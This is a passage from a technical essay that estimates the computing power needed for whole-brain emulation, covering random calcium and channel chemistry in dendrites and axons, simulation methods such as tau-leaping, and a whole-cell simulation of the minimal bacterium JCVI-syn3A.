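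In the model, glutamate opens AMPA receptors, and the resulting rise in voltage opens calcium channels. The calcium that enters opens two kinds of potassium channel, BK and SK2, which bring the voltage back down. If every step followed its average, the same input would produce the same burst each time. With random reactions and channels, the bursts varied strongly, as they do in recordings from rats. Most of the variation came from the way calcium opens the potassium channels. In Chen, Carel and colleagues' 100 runs of the full tree, the voltage began to vary between runs after a first peak at about 18 milliseconds, just as calcium started to open these channels.

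Randomness in small parts often averages out in a large cell. The review *Purkinje cell models* gives this as the reason most models of whole cells use the average behaviour of many channels. Anwar and colleagues found that the randomness averaged out quickly in larger models with only voltage-gated channels, but that the variation persisted with calcium-activated channels. During a burst, there are moments when the dendrite could either fire another spike or stop, and a small fluctuation can then decide the outcome for a whole stretch of dendrite.

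Real dendrites are variable too. *Simultaneous dendritic voltage and calcium imaging and somatic recording from Purkinje neurons* reports recordings from awake mice in which four neighbouring segments of a dendrite, each about 50 micrometres long, responded differently to the same input. This fits the model but is only weak evidence for it, because the segments may also have been receiving different signals from other neurons.

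So an emulation that used only averages would probably get Purkinje bursts wrong. But it may not have to count individual calcium ions. Matveev simulated a single calcium channel 33 nanometres from a sensor that makes a vesicle fuse after binding five ions. One version moved every ion and binding protein at random, while the other used the average calcium concentration to set the probability that the sensor would bind its next ion. The two versions gave nearly the same distribution of waiting times until fusion, even when only about 50 ions entered. The random version took several weeks on two workstations with 24 simulations running at once, and the average version took less than a minute of processor time.

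The agreement is surprising, because the number of ions near the sensor fluctuates wildly. To see why it happens, consider the average rate of binding, which depends on the product of two fluctuating numbers:

average of (ions × free sites) = (average ions) × (average free sites) + covariance

A model based on averages leaves out only the covariance, which measures whether the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. Ions near the sensor come and go so quickly that the sensor's state depends little on how many are there at any moment. The covariance is therefore small, even when the fluctuations are large.

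These results don't conflict with those of Anwar and colleagues, because Matveev's conclusion applies only if calcium doesn't affect the channels that let it in. In a Purkinje dendrite, calcium does affect them, because it opens potassium channels, which change the voltage, and the change in voltage opens or closes the calcium channels.

Averaging over calcium channels is also riskier than averaging over ions. Suppose that the chance of a potassium channel being open rises with the fourth power of the calcium concentration. If a nearby calcium channel is open a tenth of the time and raises calcium from near zero to 1 micromole per litre, the average concentration is 0.1 micromoles per litre. But the potassium channel would be open 1,000 times as often as it would be at a steady 0.1. The real difference is smaller, because the chance of being open can't exceed 1. The emulation needs to include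 these pulses, but it can still treat the calcium in each pulse as a smooth concentration.

This kind of model would have random channels and averaged calcium. Its chemistry would need about 8×10^22 FLOPS, assuming the Purkinje model's 15 substances, the roadmap's 10^16 compartments, 50 operations per substance per step and 10^4 steps per second. Following every calbindin jump would need several thousand times more. Nobody seems to have shown that the averaged model would be enough to reproduce Purkinje bursts. Anwar and colleagues found that local differences in calcium concentration also mattered in their larger models, and averaged compartments would capture only some of those differences.

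### Leaping over events and mixing methods

A modeller who needs randomness in the chemistry can still avoid simulating every event. The best-known method is **tau-leaping**, also devised by Gillespie. The program picks an interval τ short enough that the propensities barely change. For each reaction, it draws the number of events in that interval from a Poisson distribution with mean aτ, where a is the reaction's propensity, and applies them all at once.

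A voxel half a micrometre wide, with calbindin at the density of spine 37, holds about 3,400 calbindin molecules, and around 230 of them leave in 0.1 milliseconds. Gillespie's original method would process each jump separately, but leaping replaces them with one random number for each of the six neighbouring voxels. Leaping saves no computation for free calcium in small voxels, because most of them contain no calcium ions and there are no events to combine. It can also produce impossible results, such as five ions leaving a voxel that had three, unless the program checks for this.

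For this reason, programs often combine the two. NeuroRD, one of the four programs that Keto and colleagues compared, leaps over frequent events and simulates rare ones exactly. Methods of this type also suit graphics processors. Chen and De Schutter cite two programs that move molecules in batches and ran more than 100 times as fast on graphics processors as an exact simulation did on an ordinary processor. Both programs used cubic voxels, which fit the shape of a real dendrite poorly.

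Hybrid methods go further and use different kinds of model for different parts of a cell. McCabe and colleagues suggest one for synapses, with ordinary equations for the membrane, concentrations that vary in space for the bulk of the cell, and individual particles only in the spine. They warn that joining the parts is difficult. When a calcium ion leaves the spine, the model has to convert it into a tiny increase in concentration, and it has to convert the concentration outside back into whole ions at the right random moments.

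Hepburn and colleagues built a hybrid version of STEPS for vesicles, which are too large to treat as points. A synaptic vesicle is about as wide as a tetrahedron in their model of a synapse. The hybrid represents each vesicle as a solid sphere that can't overlap other vesicles or pass through membranes, but it still represents ordinary molecules as counts in each tetrahedron. Proteins on the vesicle's surface can react with molecules in any tetrahedron the vesicle overlaps.

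Vesicles diffuse so slowly that the program needs to move them only every 0.1 to 1 milliseconds. Even moving a vesicle 10,000 times a second adds almost nothing to the work of simulating the molecules around it. Hepburn and colleagues wanted to simulate the recycling of vesicles, which takes minutes, far longer than molecular dynamics can simulate. In a test with 70% of the volume taken up by mitochondria and other vesicles, the vesicles slowed down as they ran into obstacles, in line with an earlier model.

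### Signals that spread outside cells

Neurons also communicate through chemicals that drift through the tissue between them. Dopamine can act on receptors several micrometres from where a neuron released it. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through membranes, and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, can keep spreading for many seconds. A map of the brain's synapses doesn't show which neurons these signals reach.

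The best evidence that this matters comes from the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram has been known for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium in the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals did not spread as the wiring diagram predicted. Part of the reason was signalling outside synapses, which they identified using mutant worms with a defect in releasing the vesicles that carry neuropeptides. Some of these signals took less than a second to affect neurons with no direct connection to the sender.

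That speed is plausible in such a small animal. A neuropeptide that diffuses at 50 square micrometres per second takes about a third of a second to spread 10 micrometres, but about half a minute to spread 100 micrometres. In a human brain, such signals would either stay local or act slowly. An emulation that left them out could still make serious errors, for example in mood or alertness.

Including them takes remarkably little computing power. Dividing the brain into voxels 10 micrometres wide gives 1.2×10^12 voxels. Dopamine diffuses through brain tissue at about 300 square micrometres per second, so a grid solver needs only 18 steps per second. Allowing 100 steps per second and 100 different substances:

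1.2×10^12 voxels × 100 substances × 10 operations × 100 steps per second ≈ 10^17 FLOPS

This is about 4% of LineShine's theoretical peak. Nitric oxide diffuses faster and might need 200 steps per second, but one substance hardly affects the total. Sandberg and Bostrom's mistaken count of about 10^18 voxels would raise the estimate to 10^23 FLOPS.

The neuron models also need the concentrations as inputs. Each voxel contains about 800 synapses, and looking up one concentration per synapse 100 times a second would add another 10^17 operations per second. The Blue Brain Project planned to split the work in a similar way, using the NEURON program to calculate voltages and STEPS to calculate how ions spread between cells on a coarser grid. Finding out which neurons release each substance, and which have receptors for it, looks much harder than running the calculation.

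A 10-micrometre grid may be too coarse for some signals. If transporters remove dopamine after about 50 milliseconds, it spreads roughly 10 micrometres, so one voxel would average the high concentration next to a release site with the low concentration at the edge of the cloud. Calcium might need a finer grid too. *Dendritic Spikes and Their Influence on Extracellular Calcium Signaling* (2000) discusses the possibility that changes in calcium outside cells carry information, and such changes would be strongest next to an active dendrite.

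With voxels 1 micrometre wide, an explicit grid solver would need 10^5 times as much computing power, or 10^22 FLOPS, which equals the roadmap's estimate for the entire electrical model. But most of the 100 substances would not need voxels that small. Using the finer grid for only dopamine and calcium would take about 2×10^20 FLOPS.

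## A whole bacterial cell simulated through one cell cycle

The MCell model of spine 37 includes about one protein in twenty, and the Purkinje cell model tracks 15 kinds of molecule, so scaling either up to a brain means guessing what the missing chemistry would add. Modellers can now include most of the chemistry of one very simple bacterium. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its whole life cycle in one model that covers metabolism, the reading and copying of genes, growth and division.

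### What the cell contains

The bacterium is JCVI-syn3A, which the J. Craig Venter Institute made by synthesising the genome of a natural bacterium and removing almost every gene the cell could live without. The first fully stripped-down version took three hours to double, so the institute put 19 genes back. JCVI-syn3A divides roughly every 105 minutes. It has 493 genes, compared with more than 20,000 in humans, on one circular chromosome of 543,000 base pairs.

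The simulated cell is a sphere about 400 nanometres across, with a volume of 0.034 cubic micrometres, about twice that of spine 37. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the model and gives counts of the cell's molecules. The cell has 503 ribosomes, which build proteins, and about 77,000 other proteins. It also has 5,800 transfer RNAs, which bring amino acids to the ribosomes, but only about 200 messenger RNAs, the working copies of genes that ribosomes read.

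That comes to 2.3 million proteins per cubic micrometre, within Milo's range of 2 to 4 million for cells in general. The bacterium is therefore about as crowded as a neuron should be, so scaling up the computing power needed to simulate it by volume is not obviously unreasonable.

### Four methods in one simulation

The 2022 model already had 7,765 kinds of molecule and more than 7,200 reactions. Some of these molecules are very common and others very rare, so the modellers used different methods for different processes. The newsletter article *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, from Plenty of Room, lists which methods they used for which processes in 2026.

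The 2022 model uses ordinary concentration equations for metabolism. Its small cell takes up 15,000 glucose molecules a second, or nearly 100 million over a full cycle, and each goes through a chain of reactions. Simulating those events one by one would take a lot of computing and change the results very little.

The cell has only 200 messenger RNAs for 452 protein-coding genes, so the average gene has less than half a copy at any moment, and the model has to use whole molecules and random events. The program treats copying genes into RNA and loading transfer RNAs with amino acids as random reactions in a well-mixed cell, as in Gillespie's algorithm. It also tracks location when simulating how proteins are built and messenger RNA is broken down, because a messenger RNA has to drift to a ribosome before a protein can be built from it. This part of the simulation divides the cell into voxels.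 According to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*, the voxels are 10 nanometres wide, half the width of a ribosome, so ribosomes need special treatment.

The chromosome needs mechanics as well as chemistry, since it has to bend, avoid the ribosomes and untangle itself from its own copy. Gilbert, Thornburg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, built a model of it as a ring of 54,338 beads with ten base pairs each. Random kicks from the surrounding fluid move the beads, and springs between them give the DNA its stiffness. (A near-atomic version of the whole cell had over 500 million beads, more than GROMACS could handle.)

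Even with beads this coarse, the time step is only 0.1 nanoseconds, so a full cell cycle would take about 7×10^13 steps, or more than 200 years of computing at 10,000 steps per second. Gilbert and colleagues therefore simulated only around a millionth of the chromosome's real movement. In the cell, certain proteins pull the DNA into loops, and each pull takes on the order of a second. The program makes a pull, lets the chromosome settle into a low-energy shape, simulates one microsecond of movement, and then makes the next pull. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, simulated time no longer corresponds to biological time.

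The four methods exchange results as they run. For example, the supply of DNA building blocks from metabolism sets how fast the chromosome replicates, and the spatial model is updated with the chromosome's position.

### How closely it matches the real cell

Thornburg's team simulated 50 cells, each with slightly different starting conditions. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduced measured ribosome counts, the spread of protein numbers and the lifetimes of messenger RNAs.

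The two-minute match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the team used imaging data to constrain how the cell grows and repeatedly refined the simulations against experiments. The real cycle length is also uncertain by more than two minutes, since the team's papers report values from about 100 to 110 minutes. The messenger RNA lifetimes are better evidence. In the 2022 model, they resulted from each RNA's length and the time it took to diffuse to the complexes that break it down, and they roughly agreed with the average of two minutes measured in a related bacterium.

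An emulation has to reproduce what happens inside the cell as well as the timing of its cycle, and the models' accuracy on the former is less certain. In 2022, Thornburg and colleagues found that 34% of the enzymes that copy genes into RNA were active early in the cycle in their model, which they found reassuring because calculations for the bacterium *E. coli* gave a range of 16 to 36%. ScienceBlog gives roughly 70% for the 2026 model. The figures may refer to different parts of the cycle, but a twofold change between versions suggests that knowing the growth rate isn't enough to determine what happens inside the cell.

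The model has two known gaps. It doesn't let several ribosomes read one messenger RNA at once, so it makes too little of some proteins, particularly large ones. It also pushes the two finished chromosomes apart with an artificial force, because nobody knows how this cell separates them. The 2023 simulations had the same problem with a smaller test chromosome, whose copies untangled almost completely but moved less than halfway to their proper places.

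### From one bacterium to a brain

The team's research centre, QCB (2026), puts the total computing time at 15,000 GPU-hours on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois. That is plausible, because each of the 50 simulations used two GPUs for four to six days, which comes to 9,600 to 14,400 GPU-hours in all. NCSA (2026), which runs Delta, says the simulation used two GPU nodes, and a standard node has at least four GPUs. But eight GPUs per simulation would have taken at least 38,000 GPU-hours, so "two GPUs" must be right.

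The GPUs were Nvidia A100s, according to ScienceBlog. Delta also has other types, but ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU* defines Delta's unit of computing time as one hour on an A100 and counts an hour on the newer H200 as three units. The 15,000 hours are therefore probably A100 hours or their equivalent.

Each cell then cost 300 GPU-hours for 1.75 hours of life. Running in real time would take:

300 / 1.75 ≈ 170 GPUs per cell

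The cell starts at 0.034 cubic micrometres and roughly doubles, so 0.05 is a fair average. Filling a brain's volume with such cells gives:

(1.2×10^15 / 0.05) × 170 ≈ 4×10^18 GPUs

An A100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^13 FLOPS at high precision and twice that at ordinary precision, so the total is 4×10^31 to 8×10^31 FLOPS. LineShine would need between half a million and a million years to simulate one second.

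The 2022 model provides a check on this estimate. Its spatial version covered only the first 20 minutes of the cell cycle, before the cell had grown much or begun to copy its DNA, and took 8 hours on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU. Running it in real time would take the computing power of 24 V100s per cell, or about 10^31 FLOPS for a brain. This is arguably a better basis for a brain estimate than a full cell cycle, since most neurons never divide.

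| Basis of the estimate | FLOPS for a brain |
|---|---|
| Purkinje dendrite in STEPS, 15 kinds of molecule | 10^29 |
| Roadmap level 9, distribution of complexes | 10^30 |
| Every protein as a particle, 1,000 operations per move | 4×10^30 |
| Minimal cell, first 20 minutes (2022) | 10^31 |
| Minimal cell, full cycle (2026) | 4×10^31 to 8×10^31 |
| Every protein at MCell's speed | 5×10^32 |
| Roadmap level 10, single molecules | 10^43 |

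The two estimates based on the bacterium are 10 to 80 times the roadmap's figure for level 9, and more than eleven orders of magnitude below its figure for level 10. Yet the simulation follows individual proteins and RNAs, as level 10 is meant to.

Running in real time would also require 170 GPUs to split the work of simulating one tiny cell without wasting any time, which they couldn't. But with two GPUs per cell, as in the actual runs, 5×10^16 GPUs, far more than exist, would simulate a second of this chemistry in 55 to 80 seconds. That speed would be tolerable for an emulation that didn't need to keep up with the outside world.

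### Why the estimate could be far off

Simulating the chromosome took half of the hardware. Yates writes that copying the chromosome had nearly doubled the running time until Andrew Maytin, a graduate student on the team, gave it a separate GPU. A brain model could do without that GPU for almost all of its cells, because few brain cells divide.

Voxel size matters more. A protein diffusing at 10 square micrometres a second jumps between 10-nanometre voxels about 600,000 times a second. In 100-nanometre voxels, which are narrow enough to simulate calcium in a dendrite, it would jump a hundredth as often. If jumps account for most of the computation, using wider voxels and leaving out the chromosome would lower the 2026 estimate to about 3×10^29 FLOPS, not far from the Purkinje figure. Better code might lower it further, since the 2026 estimate allows roughly 25,000 peak operations per jump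 and 1,000 should be plenty.

But a neuron's chemistry is much more complicated than that of JCVI-syn3A, which has kept few of the proteins that regulate other proteins. Synapses are full of such proteins. A program can handle a list of 7,765 kinds of molecule, but CaMKII has 10^14 states, so the program would have to apply rules as it ran, and GPUs are usually worse at such irregular work.

The bacterium also has nothing like a neuron's voltage pulses. Calculating voltages would add almost nothing to the total computation, but the electrical and chemical parts of the simulation might have to update each other thousands of times per simulated second. Fast-moving calcium would add more computation unless the modeller treated it as a concentration.

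Some of these corrections raise the estimate and others lower it, and the one for missing regulation is the hardest to quantify. Anything from 10^29 to 10^33 FLOPS seems defensible for simulating all of a brain's proteins this way.

### Using the expensive model to build a cheap one

The more useful result for emulation may be how the team used the spatial model in 2022. It was too slow to run for long, so Thornburg and colleagues simulated eight cells for 20 minutes each. They used these runs to work out how often molecules find each other and how long messenger RNAs last. They then put those numbers into a version that treats the cell as well mixed and runs on ordinary processors, and used it to simulate 207 cells over a complete cycle.

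An emulation would need a reduced model of this kind, and this one did fairly well. *Plenty of Room* gives its doubling time as 97 minutes, compared with 105 minutes for the 2026 model. Part of the difference may not come from how the models treat space, since the team also changed other things between the two versions.

In 33 of the 207 simulated cells, metabolism stalled because the cell ran out of phosphoenolpyruvate, a compound it needs both to take up glucose and to make ATP, its energy carrier. The metabolic equations are deterministic, so these cells presumably differed from the healthy ones because of chance differences in which proteins they had made. A modeller can use averages for a process with millions of molecules and still get varied outcomes, as long as the rare molecules that control it are simulated randomly.

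### What researchers had to measure first

Zan Luthey-Schulten, who leads the team, traces the work to a series of papers that began in 2018. One of them, *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, mapped the cell's metabolism and found support for 98% of its enzyme reactions, but the function of 30 essential genes remained unclear. Another, *Generating Chromosome Geometries in a Minimal Cell From Cryo-Electron Tomograms*, took the cell's shape and the position of each ribosome from three-dimensional electron microscope images. The modellers also needed a count of each protein. For the 2026 work, their collaborators added new DNA sequencing and imaging, which showed that the cell divides symmetrically.

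Although JCVI-syn3A is among the best-studied simple cells, the researchers had to take most reaction rates from decades of work on related organisms. They had only relative measurements of the amounts of the cell's small molecules, so they scaled figures from *E. coli*.

A brain would be easier in one respect, because the same proteins recur at synapse after synapse and biochemists would have to measure most rates only once, or once per type of cell. But an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, whereas the bacterial model scatters most of its proteins at random and is meant to behave like a typical cell. If real spines are as sensitive to a few copies of PP1 as the model of spine 37 is, typical protein counts wouldn't always be accurate enough.

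## Random ion channel opening in thin axons and dendrites

An ion channel in a thin axon is the clearest case of a single molecule changing what a neuron does. Heat makes each channel open and close at random, and the voltage across the membrane only changes the odds. Neuroscientists call this randomness channel noise. A thick axon has so many channels that their fluctuations nearly cancel. In the thinnest axons, one channel that stays open unusually long can start a spike, the voltage pulse that travels along the axon, without any input to the neuron.

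### How one channel can start a spike

When a sodium channel opens, positive charge flows in and raises the voltage, which makes nearby sodium channels more likely to open. Above a threshold voltage, this feedback becomes self-sustaining and produces a spike. Potassium channels then open and bring the voltage back down.

How far one channel can push the voltage depends on the axon's input resistance, which is the voltage change per unit of current entering at one point. For a long axon of diameter d it is

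R = √(R_m × R_a) / (π × d^(3/2))

where R_m is the resistance of a unit area of membrane and R_a is the resistivity of the fluid inside. Halving the diameter makes R 2.8 times as large.

*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) simulates an axon 0.2 micrometres thick. With the paper's values for the membrane and the fluid, the axon's input resistance is about 4 billion ohms. An open sodium channel has a resistance of about 50 billion ohms, and roughly 115 millivolts drive sodium through it. If the channel stayed open, it would shift the voltage by about 9 millivolts. An opening of one millisecond, which is long for such a channel, shifts it by only about 2 millivolts because the membrane takes time to charge. In an axon ten times as thick, even a channel that never closed would shift the voltage by only 0.3 millivolts.

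A thin axon also has fewer channels to average over. If N channels are each open with probability p, the typical fluctuation in their current, as a fraction of its average, is

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

White, Rubinstein and Kay use this ratio in *Channel noise in neurons* to show that relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of channels. At 60 sodium channels per square micrometre, the density in *Effect of channel noise on the propagating AP wave form*, a 100-micrometre stretch of axon 0.2 micrometres thick has about 3,800 sodium channels. If one in a thousand is open, about four are open on average, and the current typically fluctuates by half its average.

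### The thinnest usable axon

In 2005, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin studied how thin an axon could be before channel noise made it unusable. According to Rockefeller University Press' *Axon size matters*, they modelled rodent and squid axons, including the behaviour of single channels, and found that the rate of spontaneous spikes rose exponentially as the axon got thinner. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* puts the diameter at which these spikes became noticeable (more than one every 50 seconds) at 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres, with the lower figure for an axon from a mammalian pyramidal cell. Below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, spontaneous spikes were so frequent that the axon could no longer carry a signal.

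Real axons come close to this limit but don't seem to cross it. Faisal and Laughlin give average diameters of 0.2 micrometres for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum and 0.3 for the local branches of pyramidal cell axons, and a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for some pain fibres. This suggests that noise limits how small axons can be, but there may be other limits too. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* found that small patches of neuron would fire spontaneously more than 10 times a second and would also lack room for the mitochondria that power the spikes.

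### Spikes that arrive early or late

Above the limit, the noise mostly affects when spikes arrive. Faisal and Laughlin sent the same random-looking input current into a simulated axon 2 millimetres long and 0.2 micrometres thick, in 60 trials of 10 seconds each. Only the random behaviour of the channels differed between trials.

The standard deviation of spike timing was 0.38 milliseconds where the spikes started and about 0.6 milliseconds after they had travelled 2 millimetres. If the variation added along the axon was independent of the variation at the start, its standard deviation was about 0.46 milliseconds, since variances add. The information carried by each spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. In every axon tested, fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive, because stopping a spike requires many sodium channels to stay closed at once.

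A spike's speed varies because it depends on the few sodium channels that open at its leading edge. Occasionally, several channels further along had already opened by chance, and the spike jumped ahead to them, by 350 micrometres in one run.

The axon in the 60 trials also produced about one spontaneous spike per second, which is as often as many cortical neurons fire. But it combined squid channels with a mammalian membrane. A purely mammalian axon of this thickness should produce far fewer spontaneous spikes, given its critical diameter of 0.15 micrometres. The effects on timing are more robust, since they persisted through 50% changes in channel densities and other properties. However, nobody had measured them directly in such thin axons, because recording from inside one is difficult.

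The noise also changes the shape of the spike, which affects how much calcium enters the end of the axon and how much neurotransmitter is released there. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* proposes this as one reason synapses respond differently to identical inputs. But in the simulations from *Diffusion approximation-based simulation of stochastic ion channels*, the spikes' durations varied less at the far end of the axon than near the start.

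Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres conducted spikes reliably. Faisal and Laughlin conclude that a model can use the average behaviour of the ion channels in these axons, except where spikes begin.

### Spikes that dendrites add or drop

Random channel opening also causes noise in the fine branches of dendrites, whose signals trigger spikes. The amount of noise depends on a neuron's shape as well as on its channels. In *Stochastic Ion Channel Gating in Dendritic Neurons*, Cannon, O'Donnell and Nolan (2010) put identical channels into digital reconstructions of 29 neurons of six types. Voltage fluctuations were relatively small in large pyramidal cells of the cortex and could be much larger in granule cells, a small type of neuron in the hippocampus. The fluctuations also grew with distance from the cell body.

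Cannon and colleagues then simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus with 1,502 synapses, each active about 5.5 times a second at random moments. They repeated one pattern of synaptic input 50 times. With averaged channels, the cell would have fired at exactly the same moments every time, but with random channels it sometimes dropped one of those spikes or added an extra one. These changes were concentrated at moments when the input brought the cell close to firing, so the random opening of channels determined whether it fired.

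Making only the dendrites' channels random reproduced nearly all of this effect, while doing the same only in the axon had much less effect. The dendrites often produced small local spikes, and whether one occurred could determine whether the whole cell fired.

These simulations show that channel noise alone can change a neuron's output, but not that it is the main source of variation. The synapses in this test delivered the same input every time, unlike real synapses. In a detailed model of another hippocampal neuron, *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* found that channel noise shifted spikes by 0.02 to 0.15 milliseconds on average, whereas random vesicle release shifted them by 2.5 milliseconds. The effect of channel noise also depends on the input. Schneidman (1998) found that spikes in a model membrane were much less precise under a steady current than under a fluctuating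 one, which carries the voltage past the threshold quickly.

### How far one extra spike spreads

One extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to, according to an estimate in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010). The estimate is based on recordings from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles its whiskers.

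If each of those extra spikes produced another 28, seven rounds would give more than 10 billion spikes, close to the number of neurons in the human cortex. Inhibition keeps total activity from growing like this. But the extra spikes and the inhibition they trigger both affect later firing, so two otherwise identical copies of the network that differ by one spike could soon have different neurons firing at different times.

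London and colleagues calculate that this amplification adds random fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts to a neuron's voltage. They conclude that the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, rather than in exactly when. Carrying information in precise timing would require large, fast, synchronised inputs that stand out from the noise, and the researchers rarely saw any.

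Malyshev (2013) found that neurons in slices of rat visual cortex respond to tiny inputs within 2 to 2.5 milliseconds, partly by firing sooner when they would have fired anyway. A small disturbance can therefore change the timing of spikes without adding to their number. ECN Berlin describes recordings in which a single spike from a pyramidal cell did not make the pyramidal cells connected to it fire, but did make an inhibitory neuron fire, which then silenced its neighbours.

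In the most direct test so far, *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) used light to add a few spikes to one neuron at a time in awake mice while monitoring 100 to 300 others. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the others fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. Doubling the number of added spikes raised the response by only about a fifth. A computer program could usually identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. The response soon faded, which suggests that average firing recovers from a disturbance, although individual spikes may still come at different times than they would have without it.

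Small disturbances can also affect behaviour. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when they felt a weak electrical stimulus in the whisker area, then made a single neuron fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, with the burst producing a response in 5% of trials on average. Inhibitory neurons had stronger but more variable effects. These rats had learned to report very faint signals, and a burst is more than one spike, so the experiment doesn't show that a single channel can change a decision. But there is now some evidence for each step from channel to spike to network to behaviour.

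### Matching the odds instead of the events

The same evidence suggests that an emulation does not have to reproduce every channel opening, even though any of them could matter. Heat opens and closes channels at random all the time, and the network amplifies the effects. If thinking depended on a particular channel opening at a particular moment, it would fail constantly, so whatever a brain does reliably must also work with a different set of random openings.

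Exact reproduction of a brain's activity would fail in any case, because small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If differences in the activity grew tenfold every 20 milliseconds, a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place would reach full size in about a third of a second. Even two runs of the same emulation could diverge if the computers added numbers in a different order. Measuring each channel's state more precisely would only slightly delay the emulation's divergence from the brain.

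The emulation needs random numbers with the right probabilities. This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's less strict criterion, that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

The criterion must be stricter, because averaging over many axons reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose 100 thin axons carry the same signal to one neuron, and each spike's arrival time varies independently by 0.6 milliseconds. The average arrival time then varies by only 0.06 milliseconds. If the emulation made every spike 0.3 milliseconds late, its error would be half the noise in a single axon but five times the noise in the average. A modeller therefore has to check the averages and spread for groups of neurons as well as single ones, and the correlations between neurons.

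Getting the odds of random channel opening wrong could seriously distort an emulation's activity. One spurious spike per second in every cortical axon would roughly double the activity of neurons that normally fire once a second. The rate of spurious spikes rises exponentially as axons get thinner, so a scan that made axons look slightly too thin could cause this error. Too little noise can be just as harmful. *Weak Noise in Neurons May Powerfully Inhibit the Generation of Repetitive Spiking* reports that weak noise can sharply reduce a neuron's firing when its input is barely strong enough to keep it firing, so a model without noise would fire too much.

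### What it costs to simulate the noise

The reference method for simulating channel noise tracks the number of channels in each state. In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a potassium channel has four identical gates that must all be open for current to pass, so it has five possible states, with zero to four gates open. A sodium channel has three gates of one kind and one of another, which gives eight states. Together, the two kinds of channel have 28 possible transitions between states. The program draws a random number of channels for each transition, using either Gillespie's algorithm or a form of tau-leaping.

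Modellers have long looked for something cheaper. Goldwyn and Shea-Brown (2011), in *The What and Where of Adding Channel Noise to the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations*, compare three ways to add noise to the ordinary equations:

- Current noise adds a random current to the voltage equation. It is the simplest, but there is no general rule for how strong the current should be, and its strength doesn't change with the voltage as real channel noise does.
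- Subunit noise adds randomness to the fraction of open gates. Modellers have used it widely, but it is wrong even with many channels.
- Conductance noise adds randomness to the fraction of open channels.

Subunit noise gives the wrong variance for the fraction of open potassium channels because it pools the gates of all the channels, when a channel opens only if its own four gates are open together. If a fraction n of the gates is open, the fraction of open channels is n^4, and with N channels its variance should be n^4(1 − n^4)/N. Subunit noise instead adds noise to a single n for the whole membrane, with variance n(1 − n)/N, and then takes the fourth power. For small fluctuations, this gives a variance of 16n^7(1 − n)/N. At rest, when n is about 0.32, this is only 36% of the correct variance. During a spike, when n may reach 0.7, it is more than twice the correct variance.

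Goldwyn and Shea-Brown found the same pattern in simulations of a membrane with 6,000 sodium and 1,800 potassium channels. Subunit noise was too weak before a spike and too strong during it, and gave the wrong average time between spikes. The best match came from a version of conductance noise that Ronald Fox and Yan-nan Lu derived in 1994 but other modellers had largely overlooked. This version tracks fluctuations in every channel state, so it also works when the voltage changes fast.

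The table shows these methods applied to a brain with the roadmap's 10^15 compartments. The calculations start from the corrected electrical estimate of 10^21 FLOPS and use rough guesses of 30 operations for each random number in the noise terms and 50 for each random count of channels.

| Method | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOPS for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged channels, no noise | 100 | 10^4 | 10^21 |
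| Current noise | 130 | 10^4 | 1.3×10^21 |
| Subunit noise | 190 | 10^4 | 2×10^21 |
| Conductance noise, all states | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Channel counts | 1,500 | 10^4 | 1.5×10^22 |
| Channel counts, short steps | 1,500 | 10^6 | 1.5×10^24 |

Simulating the noise accurately therefore takes 10 to 15 times as much computing power, if time steps of 100 microseconds are short enough. Cannon and colleagues found that such steps could capture the voltage fluctuations caused by a simple, fast-switching channel, because the membrane smooths out anything faster. But Faisal and Laughlin used steps of 1 microsecond and found that much coarser steps and compartments averaged out part of the noise in thin axons. With 1-microsecond steps, LineShine at its theoretical peak would take about six days to simulate one second. The true figure is probably lower, since thick axons need random channel opening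 only where spikes begin.

It is less clear whether noise terms are good enough in the thinnest axons. Faisal and Laughlin thought such approximations would fail in axons thinner than 1 micrometre, but they were mainly criticising versions in which the noise at each moment is independent of earlier noise. *Diffusion approximation-based simulation of stochastic ion channels* later tested newer versions on a simulated axon and found that the variability of spike times did not differ significantly from that produced by counting channels, though one version made spikes too short. Ling, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Channel based generating function approach to the stochastic Hodgkin-Huxley neuronal system*, still found that noise terms lose accuracy when there are few channels, and proposed faster ways to count them. Counting a small number of channels takes little computing power anyway.

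Even the most computationally demanding row requires less than a millionth of the 4×10^30 FLOPS needed to track every protein as a particle. The channels' behaviour depends on individual molecules, but the emulation only has to track how many channels are in each state, not the positions of their atoms.

### Noise that does something useful

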